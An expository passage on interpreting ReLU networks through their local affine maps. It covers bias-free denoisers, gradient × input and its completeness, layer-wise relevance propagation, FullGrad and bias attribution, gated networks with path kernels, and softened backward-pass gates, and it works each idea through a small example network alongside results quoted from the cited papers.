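A network without constants has to classify by its templates alone, and on CIFAR10 it scores less than five points below the best network. But the best network loses 46 points without its offset, so displaying only its templates would leave out much of what decides the class.

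*SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) reports a more extreme case in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. One autoencoder reproduced images of a white square at random angles. Without biases, the slope times the input had to produce the whole square, but when the network had biases, the offset produced most of it and the slope only corrected the edges. In an autoencoder for three-dimensional shapes, the biases of the last two layers likewise produced most of the output.

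### Denoisers without biases

Templates have been most informative in networks that remove noise from photographs. Such a network outputs an image, so the slope is a square matrix, and each row is the template for one output pixel.

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) tested ordinary denoisers on noise levels outside their training range. The networks had been trained on images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ stayed within a limited range. Outside that range the networks performed much worse, and the offset, which was small within the range, grew sharply.

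They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalization, which makes the offset zero and the output exactly A[y]y for a noisy image y. A bias-free network trained only on σ from 0 to 10 performed on par with the best denoisers at σ = 90, where its counterpart with additive constants did poorly. The pattern held for four architectures and several training ranges, on photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset.

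Each pair of networks differed only in the constants, so the comparison is good evidence that the constants prevented generalization. Mohan and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why the bias-free networks generalize so well. Those networks also handled uniform noise after training on Gaussian noise, but they did not generalize to new levels of blur in a combined deblurring task. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free design throughout a more modern architecture.

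The rows are easy to read because there is no offset. In the examples that Mohan and colleagues display, the weights in each row sum to one, so every output pixel is a weighted average of noisy pixels, although some weights are negative. In a smooth area the average takes in many surrounding pixels, and near an edge it stays on one side. As the noise increases, the averages cover larger areas. The Wiener filter, a classical method from the mid-20th century, also averages over a larger area when there is more noise, but uses the same weights everywhere and blurs the edges.

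To study the matrix as a whole, Mohan and colleagues used the *singular value decomposition*, which breaks multiplication by any matrix into steps. Each step measures how much of the input lies along one direction (a right singular vector), multiplies that amount by a number (the singular value), and adds the resulting amount of an output direction (a left singular vector). For ten photographs at σ = 50, most singular values were close to zero, so the network discarded most directions. The left and right vectors were nearly the same for the directions it kept, so the network was roughly projecting the noisy image onto a small subspace. When displayed as images, the kept directions showed features of the photograph, while the discarded ones had no visible structure. Others have since applied the decomposition to language models.

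The sum of the squared singular values, d, measures the size of this subspace. If every singular value were 0 or 1, d would be the number of directions kept. For patches of 40 × 40 pixels, d was far smaller than the 1,600 dimensions of the full space. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so the network kept fewer features of the image as noise increased. The subspace still contained almost all of the clean image at every noise level from 10 to 100, and the subspace for low noise contained more than 95% of the one for higher noise.

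This account predicts how the error grows with the noise. If the projection leaves the clean image intact, the remaining error is the noise inside the subspace, whose expected squared size is σ²d. Since d is proportional to 1/σ, the squared error is proportional to σ. A tenfold increase in σ should therefore multiply the squared error by ten, whereas with a fixed subspace it would multiply it by a hundred. The measured performance curves fit the prediction, including for networks trained only on low noise. The derivation is approximate because it treats the matrix as fixed while the noise varies, although the matrix depends partly on the noise. Even so, predicting a separate measurement supports this reading of the slopes better than a visual resemblance would.

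### Size, direction and selection

Even without biases, the inner product depends on the lengths of the template and the input as well as on how closely their directions match. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a brighter image can score higher without matching any better. In the example, the input (2, 1) is at 45 degrees to the template (1, 3), and their inner product is 5. The input (1, 0.9) lies in the same region and is closer to the template in direction, at about 30 degrees, but its inner product is only 3.7 because it is shorter.

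A step's contribution to the output depends on both its singular value and how much of the input lies along its direction, so the step with the largest singular value may not contribute the most. In the bias-free autoencoder of Druc and colleagues, the step with the largest singular value contributed 5 to the output for one square, while the step with the second-largest contributed 25.

The gates at a particular input combine the network's stored weights into a template, although the word "template" also suggests that the pattern itself is stored. Mohan and colleagues warn that their readings are very local, because small changes to an image flip gates and change the matrix. A template can also lie outside the region where the network uses it. If you feed the example network its own template, (1, 3), the second unit of layer 1 switches off and the template becomes (2, 2).

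To show that a network relies on one pattern for many inputs, you have to compare its templates, or their singular vectors, across those inputs. Druc and colleagues did this for a network that predicts the aerodynamic drag of car shapes. The leading singular vector was similar for much of the data set, and the next two were shared within smaller groups of cars.

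## Dividing the output between inputs and biases

The inner product of a template and an input is the sum of each input feature's value times its slope. The attribution method *gradient × input* takes each of these products as the feature's contribution to the output. At (2, 1) the example network has the slopes (1, 3), so x1 gets 1 × 2 = 2 and x2 gets 3 × 1 = 3.

These products measure how much each input contributes to the output, while the slope measures how much the output changes per unit of input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a formula in which someone's capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if the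 person puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

The products divide up the output only if they add up to it, a property called *completeness*. In the example they add up to 5, but f = 3.5. The difference of −1.5 comes entirely from the biases.

### Why the sum is exact without biases

In a bias-free network the offset is zero, so the output is exactly the slope times the input. The terms of that product are the gradient × input attributions, so the attributions sum to the output.

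A second proof uses only the way the output scales. For any k > 0, ReLU(ku) = k·ReLU(u), and a weighted sum with no constant scales in the same way. The whole network therefore satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x), which is called *positive homogeneity*. Differentiate both sides with respect to k and then set k = 1. The right side gives f(x), and by the chain rule the left side gives

x1·∂f/∂x1 + x2·∂f/∂x2 + ⋯ = f(x).

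This is Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. It requires the gradient to exist at x, so it does not apply where the slope jumps. It also covers some networks that are not piecewise linear, such as one that outputs the length of a vector, because length also scales with the input.

Leaky ReLUs, max-pooling and average pooling preserve positive homogeneity, but a ReLU capped at 6 does not, because doubling an input of 5 raises its output only from 5 to 6.

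Scaling also leaves every gate unchanged, because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The regions of a bias-free network are therefore cones, meaning that a region containing x contains every point on the ray from the origin through x, except the origin.

### What the biases do

In the example, the gap is the offset of −1.5, made up of −2 from the first layer's bias and 0.5 from the output bias.

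Closing the gap by setting a trained network's biases to zero would change the function being explained. At (2, 1), the example's first-layer pre-activations would be 3 and 1, its second-layer pre-activations would be 5 and 4, and its output would be 5 − 2·4 = −3. The second-layer bias of −4 had kept one unit off, and without it that unit switches on. The new products are −6 and 3, which sum to the new output.

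Biases therefore add constants to the output and help determine which gates are on. Balestriero and Baraniuk dropped the offset but kept the gates when they classified by templates alone. Doing the same in the example gives 5 instead of −3.

### The same scores from relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) computes the same scores without using gradients. It passes the output back through the network, dividing the amount that reaches each unit, called the unit's relevance, among the units that feed it. The shares are proportional to what each of those units contributed to the pre-activation. ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the absolute value of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

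With ε = 0, the calculation for the example at (2, 1) goes as follows:

- The output is 3.5 = 3 + 0.5, so a1 receives 3 and the output bias keeps 0.5.
- The pre-activation behind a1 is 3 = 4 − 1, so h1 receives 4 and h2 receives −1.
- The pre-activation behind h1 is 2 = 2 + 1 − 1. Of the relevance of 4, x1 receives 4, x2 receives 2 and the bias keeps −2.
- The pre-activation behind h2 is 1 = 2 − 1. Of the relevance of −1, x1 receives −2 and x2 receives 1.

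The totals are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, the same as gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved the equivalence in *Not Just A Black Box* by showing that the denominators of successive layers cancel. Ancona and colleagues give a more general formula, in which ε-LRP is effectively gradient × input with each activation function's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output to its pre-activation. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative both equal the gate.

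The equivalence therefore depends on the activation function. Shrikumar and colleagues state it for all piecewise-linear activations, which is too broad, because a ReLU capped at 6 has an output-to-input ratio of 0.5 but a derivative of 0 at a pre-activation of 12. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then failed to give meaningful attributions. The equivalence also requires starting the calculation from the logit and using an ε small enough to ignore. The proof doesn't cover other LRP rules, which divide the relevance differently.

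The last condition is that the denominators include the biases. If they don't, the biases' shares go to the inputs. In the example, x1 then gets about 0.78 and x2 about 2.72. These scores sum to 3.5, so they are complete, but they no longer equal gradient × input.

### Reporting every bias separately

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep the biases' shares apart from the inputs'. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no constants, so Euler's identity applies to it and gives

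f(x) = Σ x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j·∂f/∂b_j,

where the second sum covers every bias in the network. They call the slope and the bias terms together the *full-gradients*. For the example network, the equation gives these contributions at two inputs:

| Contribution of | At (2, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | −9 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 |
| First-layer bias, −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Second-layer bias, −4 | 0 | 8 |
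| Output bias, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output f | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The bias terms are constant within a region and jump at its boundary. At (2, 1), the term for the bias of −4 is zero, although setting that bias to zero would change the output from 3.5 to −2.5. A bias term measures what the bias adds with the gates fixed in their current states, so it leaves out the bias's effect on the gates.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that scores for the inputs alone can't meet both of their requirements for a *saliency map*, which has one score per input feature. *Weak dependence* requires the scores to depend only on the slope and offset of the current region, not on where in the region the input lies. Their version of completeness requires some fixed formula, not necessarily a sum, to recover the output from the scores and the input.

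The proof works by counting parameters. An affine function of D features has D slopes and one offset, but a saliency map has only D scores, so some pairs of different affine functions must have the same scores. The formula would then give the same output for both functions at every input in the region, which is impossible because they differ at nearly all of them. The existence of such pairs depends on the scores varying continuously with the slopes and offset, an assumption Srinivas and Fleuret don't state. Without continuity, one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits.

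The gradient has weak dependence but is incomplete, since adding 10 to a network's output leaves its gradient unchanged. The result does not apply to bias-free networks, because their offset is always zero. For other networks, the limitation is easy to avoid by reporting the offset along with the slope, since these D + 1 numbers together have both properties. Full-gradients also record where the offset came from.

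This record has to include constants that are not listed as bias parameters. At inference, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a parameter γ and adds a parameter β. The total constant is β − γμ/σ, but only β is listed as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret call −γμ/σ an *implicit bias* and observed that in practical networks the implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Adding up only the explicit biases can therefore miss most of the offset.

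A large network has too many bias terms to read as a list. In a convolutional network, though, each filter applies its bias at every position in the image, so its terms can be displayed as a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's *FullGrad* method takes absolute values, rescales each map, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds all the maps to the one for gradient × input. The resulting heatmap no longer sums to the output.

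Srinivas and Fleuret tested the heatmaps on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by blacking out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs. The output changed less with FullGrad's scores than with those from four other methods. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR100 images and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell most with FullGrad. But when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, FullGrad did better without the absolute values. They conclude that the choice of processing should depend on which measure matters for the application. These tests evaluate the heatmap, and the exactness of the full-gradient equation is not evidence for it.

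The equation can also be exact without being informative about the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so full-gradients attribute the whole output to the output bias. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this because their method avoids choosing a reference input. Explaining why the output is higher at 2 than at 0 still requires comparing those two inputs.

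*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) proposes using attributions to hidden units in place of FullGrad's bias terms. In the example, the first hidden layer has outputs (2, 1), and the derivatives of f with respect to them are (2, −1). Multiplying each output by its derivative gives 4 and −1, which sum to 3. The hidden values already include the first layer's biases, so only the output bias of 0.5 is left unexplained. However, the scores then belong to hidden units rather than individual pixels.

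### Spreading the biases over the inputs

In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) divide the offset among the input features instead. They first measured how much the offset matters by classifying test images with each part of the affine map alone. They also trained networks without biases.

| Data set | Trained with biases, full map | Slope times input only | Offset only | Trained without biases |
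|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% | 94.1% |

The offset alone does much better than random guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR10, 1% on CIFAR100 and 10% on Fashion-MNIST. An earlier draft of the paper, excerpted in the conference slides, gave the performance of the biases alone as 30–40% of the full network's, but the figures in the table work out to 68% for CIFAR10, 55% for CIFAR100 and 26% for Fashion-MNIST.

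The offset alone can classify images because it depends on the gates as well as the biases. The biases are the same for every image, but the gates depend on the image. The offset-only test therefore mostly measures how much information the gates contain about the class.

Wang and colleagues' method, *bias backpropagation*, works backward from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's accumulated bias among the unit's inputs, using shares that sum to 1, and then adds the contribution of the next layer's biases. The input features' final scores sum exactly to the offset.

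The shares are a matter of choice, and Wang and colleagues offer three rules. One treats a bias as compensation, so most of a negative bias goes to the inputs that raise the unit the most, with weights that grow exponentially with the size of the increase. In the example, the first unit has a bias of −1, and x1 and x2 raise it by 2 and 1. Of the −2 that this bias adds to the output, x1 gets e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, and x2 gets 27%. An equal split would also add up to −2.

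On ImageNet, between 55% and 59% of the pixels with the top bias scores, depending on the rule, were not among the top pixels for the gradient. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the biases carry complementary information, but arbitrary shares could also pick out different pixels. Their test with handwritten digits is better evidence. They deleted pixels according to the scores to change one digit into another, and bias backpropagation performed comparably to established methods.

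### Training without biases

The gap disappears if the network has no biases. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right category is among the five with the highest scores.

They also compared gradient × input with *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. With a baseline of zero, this line is part of a ray from the origin, along which the gradient of a bias-free network is constant. The average therefore equals the gradient at the input, and the two methods give the same result. In networks with biases, the line can cross many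 regions.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The difference is the gap between the two scores relative to the integrated-gradients score, averaged over features and images. In theory it should be zero without biases. The remaining difference comes from approximating the average gradient with a finite number of points.

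Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points. But this ResNet-50 is a variant designed to train without normalization layers, so a standard one might lose more accuracy without the constants in its batch normalization. The drop also varies by data set. Wang and colleagues' networks lost about four points on both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, but only 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST.

The main practical gain is speed. Gradient × input needs one gradient calculation, whereas Hesse and colleagues used 128 for integrated gradients. The difference matters most for methods that compute attributions at every training step to penalize reliance on unwanted features. In one such experiment, Hesse and colleagues predicted from survey data whether people would be alive ten years later, using 100 training examples at a time. A sampling-based method needed about 32 samples per step to match gradient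 × input on a bias-free network. With that many samples, training a ResNet-50 took about 130 times as long.

### What a bias-free network cannot compute

Positive homogeneity restricts what a network can represent. When the input is all zeros, every logit is zero, so a bias-free classifier gives every class the same probability. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, so the predicted class stays the same along each ray from the origin. A bias-free network of any depth therefore cannot separate a disk centered on the origin from a ring around it.

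This restriction can be an advantage for images, since dimming a photograph doesn't change what it shows. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of ImageNet images by scaling their normalized pixel values, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free version's stayed the same. The bias-free version's probabilities do change, because shrinking all the logits moves the softmax toward equal probabilities.

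Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that the only odd functions a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer can express are linear. (A function is odd if f(−x) = −f(x) and even if f(−x) = f(x).) The proof rewrites each unit as ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. Across all the units, the u/2 parts sum to a linear function and the |u|/2 parts sum to an even one. If the network is odd, the even part must be zero, which leaves only the linear part.

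A second hidden layer removes this limitation. For example, a network with two hidden layers and no biases can compute ReLU(x1 − |x2|) − ReLU(−x1 − |x2|), which is odd but not linear, because |x2| = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2). But *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that extra depth doesn't help if there is only one input feature, because the graph of a bias-free network is then always two straight lines meeting at zero.

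It is hard to tell from these proofs how much removing biases will hurt performance on a given task. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) constructs a two-class problem on which a certain kind of two-layer network without learned biases has an error rate above 25%, however many hidden units it has. On standard image data sets, the same kind of network did about as well as networks with biases. Hesse and colleagues therefore advise testing whether a particular network performs well enough without biases before relying on the method.

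Adding an input feature that always equals 1 makes up for the missing biases, because the network can carry that constant from layer to layer. But gradient × input then attributes part of the output to the constant feature, so we still have to decide what to do with the offset.

### Why a correct sum is not enough

Completeness is a single equation, so with two or more features it has infinitely many solutions. In the example, any pair of scores that sums to 3.5 is complete, including the 0.78 and 2.72 from LRP without biases in its denominators. Checking completeness can therefore show that something is missing without determining how to divide the credit.

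Sometimes no division of the output matches the effect of removing features. In the example, setting x1, x2 or both to zero lowers the output from 3.5 to 0.5. To match these results, each feature would need a score of 3, but the two scores would also have to sum to 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the attribution methods they study can match the effect of removing each possible subset of features unless the network behaves linearly.

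Gradient × input also depends on where each feature's zero is. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *The (un)reliability of saliency methods*. Suppose you add a constant to a feature throughout the data and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it. The hidden units and the output keep the same values. The gradient also stays the same, but gradient × input changes because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted feature value.

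In the example, a shift can even make the scores complete. If you subtract 1.5 from x1, the input (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), and the products are 0.5 and 3. If you subtract 0.5 from x2 instead, the input becomes (2, 0.5), and the products are 2 and 1.5. Both pairs sum to the output, 3.5, and neither shift changes the network's decisions. But x2 gets six times as much credit as x1 after the first shift and less credit than x1 after the second.

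Whoever prepares the data for a bias-free network still has to decide which origin is right before training, because the network has no biases to adjust. For a sum of money, zero means there is none, so it makes sense to give the feature no credit. For a photograph, zero may mean black or, after the usual subtraction of the average, a medium shade. A pixel with that value gets a score of zero however much the network's decision depends on it.

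## Separating the gates from the weights they select

Gradient × input multiplies each feature by its slope, which is the sum of the values of the active paths that start at that feature. A *path* starts at one input feature, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, and it is active if all its gates are on.

The example network has eight paths, four from each input:

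| Units on the path | Value from x1 | Value from x2 | At (2, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, a1 | 1 · 2 · 1 = 2 | 1 · 2 · 1 = 2 | active | active |
| h2, a1 | 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1 | (−1) · (−1) · 1 = 1 | active | active |
| h1, a2 | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 | inactive | active |
| h2, a2 | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 | (−1) · 1 · (−2) = 2 | inactive | active |

At (2, 1), x1 has active paths with values 2 and −1, and x2 has active paths with values 2 and 1, so the slope is (1, 3). At (3, 1), all the paths are active and the slope is (−3, 3). Multiplying out the matrix product gives the same sums, because each term corresponds to a path through one unit per layer. A bias works like an input whose paths start at the bias's unit. For example, the first-layer bias of −1 has one active path at (2, 1), with value 2, so it contributes −2.

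Path sums are useful for reasoning about a network but not for computing its slope. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units has about 150,000 weights and about 210 billion paths to each output.

The weights in the sum determine the values of the paths and also help determine which paths are active. At (2, 1) the second unit of layer 2 is off, so the derivative of the output with respect to each of that unit's incoming weights is zero, even though those weights are part of the reason it is off. If you raise its weight on h1 from 1 to 2, its pre-activation goes from −1 to 1, the gate opens, and the output falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The gradient doesn't reflect this change because it is computed with the gates held fixed.

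### One vector for the gate and another for the value

In a ReLU unit, the same weight vector w sets the gate and supplies the value w·x. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, give each job its own vector. Their *gated linear unit*, or GaLU, outputs

1[u·x > 0] · (w·x),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If u = w, this is a ReLU. If not, w·x can be far from zero where the gate flips, so the output can jump at a region's boundary.

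GaLUs, whose gates are either 0 or 1, differ from the similarly named GLUs in many language models. A GLU multiplies one weighted sum by a smooth function of another, so its output is not piecewise linear. Training adjusts the weights in both sums.

A small change to u almost never flips the gate, so the derivative of the output with respect to u is zero and gradient descent can't train u. Fiat and colleagues therefore choose the gate vectors at random and leave them fixed. A network with one hidden layer is then linear in its trainable weights, and fitting it by squared error is ordinary linear regression on randomly gated copies of the input.

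This makes it possible to prove results that are hard to prove for ReLU networks. With d input features and m examples that are not too similar, Fiat and colleagues show that about m/d units are enough to fit any labels exactly, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is close to the minimum, because k units have kd trainable weights and fitting m arbitrary numbers takes at least m weights. The best comparable proof they cite for ReLU networks needs about m²/d units, although in practice slightly more than m/d units are enough.

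"Decoupling Gating from Linearity" presents GaLU networks as a simplified model and doesn't claim that GaLU and ReLU networks train equally well. It notes that in some problems, using the same vector for the gate and the value steers training in a better direction, since each update to the value also moves the gate.

### Path features, path values and the kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, extended the separation to networks of any depth. They describe a network without biases by two very long vectors, each with one entry per path:

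- The *neural path feature* φ(x) contains, for each path, the value of the input where the path starts times the product of the gates along it.
- The *neural path value* v contains the product of the weights along each path.

The output is their inner product, φ(x)·v. In the example at (2, 1), the features of the four active paths are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their values are 2, −1, 2 and 1. The inner product is 4 − 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is the slope times the input. The offset of −1.5 is added separately.

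The output is linear in the path features, although those features are not linear in x. Only φ changes from one input to another, so the similarity of two inputs in terms of their path features is φ(x)·φ(x′), which Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the *neural path kernel*. It equals the inner product x·x′ times the number of paths from any one input feature that are active for both inputs. For (2, 1) and (3, 1), x·x′ is 7 and two paths from each feature are active for both inputs, so the kernel is 14.

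A kernel method predicts the output for a new input by combining training examples according to their similarity to it. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that if the gates are fixed and the layers are extremely wide, training the weights by gradient descent amounts to a kernel method with the neural path kernel. The proof assumes that every weight starts at +σ or −σ at random, independently of the gates. Each path has D weights, and the derivative of its value with respect to each weight has size σ^(D−1). The random signs make the cross terms between different paths average out as the width grows, leaving D·σ^(2(D−1)) times the neural path kernel. The gates therefore affect learning only through how many active paths the inputs share.

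### Random, learned and copied gates

To test the gates' role in networks of ordinary size, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built *deep gated networks*, each made of two networks with the same layout. The gating network processes the input with ReLUs, and its gates switch the corresponding units of the value network on and off. The value network has its own weights and produces the output.

They compared several ways of setting the gates:

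- *Random:* the gating network keeps its random starting weights, and only the value network is trained.
- *Copied:* the gates come from a trained ReLU network, and the value network starts from new random weights.
- *Learned together:* both networks are trained at once, with a smooth gate between 0 and 1 so that gradients can reach the gating network.

The table shows test accuracy. SGD and Adam are training algorithms, and the pooled network averages each filter's responses over the whole image.

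| Data and network | Random gates | Learned together | Copied gates | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02% | 98.22% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92% | 63.21% | 63.06% | 67.02% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86% | 69.45% | 71.40% | 72.43% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, pooled, Adam | 67.09% | 77.12% | 79.68% | 80.32% |

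Random gates are nearly good enough for MNIST, but with the pooled network on CIFAR10 they fall 13 points short. This may explain why the fixed random gates used by Fiat and colleagues looked adequate. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, Fiat and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where a ReLU network was only marginally better.

Copied gates usually recover most of the difference. Lakshminarayanan and Singh copied gates from the pooled network at six stages of its training. The new value network's accuracy rose steadily, from 72% with gates from the first stage to 79.43% with gates from the last. A kernel method equivalent to an infinitely wide network, whose gates don't adapt to the data, scored 77.43%. Training therefore improves the gates in a way that raises accuracy on new images.

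### Shuffled layers and a blank input

In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality* (2021), Lakshminarayanan and Singh pointed out that the path count in the kernel is a product over layers. Each layer's factor is the number of its gates that are open for both inputs. In the example, (2, 1) and (3, 1) share two open gates in layer 1 and one in layer 2, so they share 2 × 1 = 2 paths per feature.

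The order of the factors doesn't matter, so applying the gates of one layer to another layer of the value network leaves the kernel unchanged. Giving the value network an input of all ones replaces x·x′ with a constant, but the gates still depend on the image. In theory, then, neither change should do much harm, at least in very wide networks.

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, report accuracies for both changes, using gating networks that had already been trained:

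| Network and data | Ordinary ReLU network | Value network sees the image | Sees only ones | Sees only ones, layers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Four-layer convolutional, CIFAR10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

The value network trains with the shuffled gates from the start. Shuffling the gates of a finished network, by contrast, can change its output. In the example at (2, 1), swapping the two layers' gates while keeping the weights changes the output from 3.5 to 8.5.

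Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that looking for readable features in the value network's hidden layers is a mistake, and that their results challenge the usual view that networks build up features layer by layer. I think only the first conclusion follows.

 The gating network still receives the image and processes it layer by layer, and the gates carry the results across.

The all-ones test with hard gates also shows that a network can classify about as well as an ordinary one even when every slope in its exact affine maps is zero. The output depends only on which gates are on, so within each region it is constant and equal to the offset. Wang and colleagues' offset-only test showed a less extreme version of this.

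If interpreting the value network is the wrong approach, the alternative is to interpret the gating network, but its ReLUs make it as hard to read as any other network. The 2021 paper therefore removes them. In a *deep linearly gated network*, each gate's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the gate switches at a flat hyperplane and you can display its weights as an image.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that this design keeps more than 83.5% of the accuracy of standard networks. That summary is generous, since accuracy dropped by as much as 12 points. With VGG-16, it fell from 93.6% to 87.0% on CIFAR10 and from 73.4% to 61.5% on CIFAR100. Allowing max-pooling in the gating network raised the lower accuracies to 92.1% and 69.1%, but the gates then no longer depend linearly on the input.

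### How much of the learning is in the gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments with copied gates support the claim that a ReLU network's learned gates are good enough features for a new set of weights, trained on the same labeled images, to nearly match the original network. The result varies, however. With the plain convolutional network and SGD, copied gates recovered only about half of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network. The experiments do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates.

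Random gates contain no learned information, yet a network that uses them still reaches 67% on CIFAR10 when the weights behind them are trained. Chance is 10%, so training those weights accounts for 57 of the 70 points by which the ordinary network, at 80%, exceeds chance. Learned gates account for most of the remaining 13 points, which is an important share of the improvement but not almost all of it.

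"Stored" is also misleading, because the experiments separate two uses of the same parameters, not two places where a network keeps information. In an ordinary ReLU network, the weights, biases and input determine every gate, so the gates can't contain anything about the training data that the weights and biases lack.

None of this makes the gates interpretable. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite earlier work by Srivastava and colleagues, who found that images of the same class have more similar gate patterns than images of different classes. So someone can use a pattern to identify a class without knowing what any single gate responds to. Each gate in a linear gating network has a weight vector that people can inspect, but the evidence for the network's interpretability is that its gates are linear. The reported results measure accuracy, not what people learn from the weights. Lakshminarayanan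 and colleagues leave it to others to study what these networks mean in particular domains.

A deep gated network is also a different network from the one that supplied its gates. The 2020 paper describes the setup as an idealized model for studying gates, not a replacement for ReLU networks. Whether gates count as part of a mechanism is a separate dispute.

### Softening the gates in the backward pass

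Another approach leaves the network unchanged and alters the gates only when computing the explanation. Satkiewicz called the results *excitation pullbacks*. The LessWrong post *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable* presents them as a way to reach an implicit linear model inside a ReLU network and links the idea to the neural path kernel. A model that is linear in the path features can still be highly nonlinear in the input. A commenter's objection that linear models can't do what neural networks do therefore holds only for models that are linear in the input.

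In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) define a *pullback* as the slope of the map the network currently applies, carried back from a chosen output to the input. For a ReLU network, this is the gradient. They modify it by replacing each gate's 1 or 0 in the backward pass with a number in between, close to 1 if the pre-activation is well above zero and close to 0 if it is well below. The forward pass does not change, so the network's decisions stay the same.

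The softened slope is justified because it approximates the average slope over inputs near x, under two assumptions. The first is that each unit's pre-activation varies over those inputs around its current value z, with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. The unit is then on for a fraction Φ(z/σ) of them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second is that the units vary independently.

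In the example at (2, 1), the pre-activations are 2, 1, 3 and −1. With σ = 1, the softened gates are about 0.98, 0.84, 1.00 and 0.16. All eight paths now contribute, and the slope changes from (1, 3) to about (0.53, 2.75). The slope for x1 is lower because the closed gate is now partly open, and beyond x1 = 2.5, where that gate opens fully, the slope for x1 is −3. The softened slope therefore partly reflects a nearby region, but it is no longer the exact rate of change at (2, 1), and multiplying it by the input gives 3.8 instead of 5.

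Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation procedures and compared the results on five measures, which makes 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. On the two convolutional networks, where pullbacks differ from gradients only in the softening, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40.

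For a single backward pass on the ResNet-50 network, the results included:

| Measure | Gradient | Softened pullback |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the image (lower is better) | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Maximum sensitivity: change in the explanation when the image changes slightly (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
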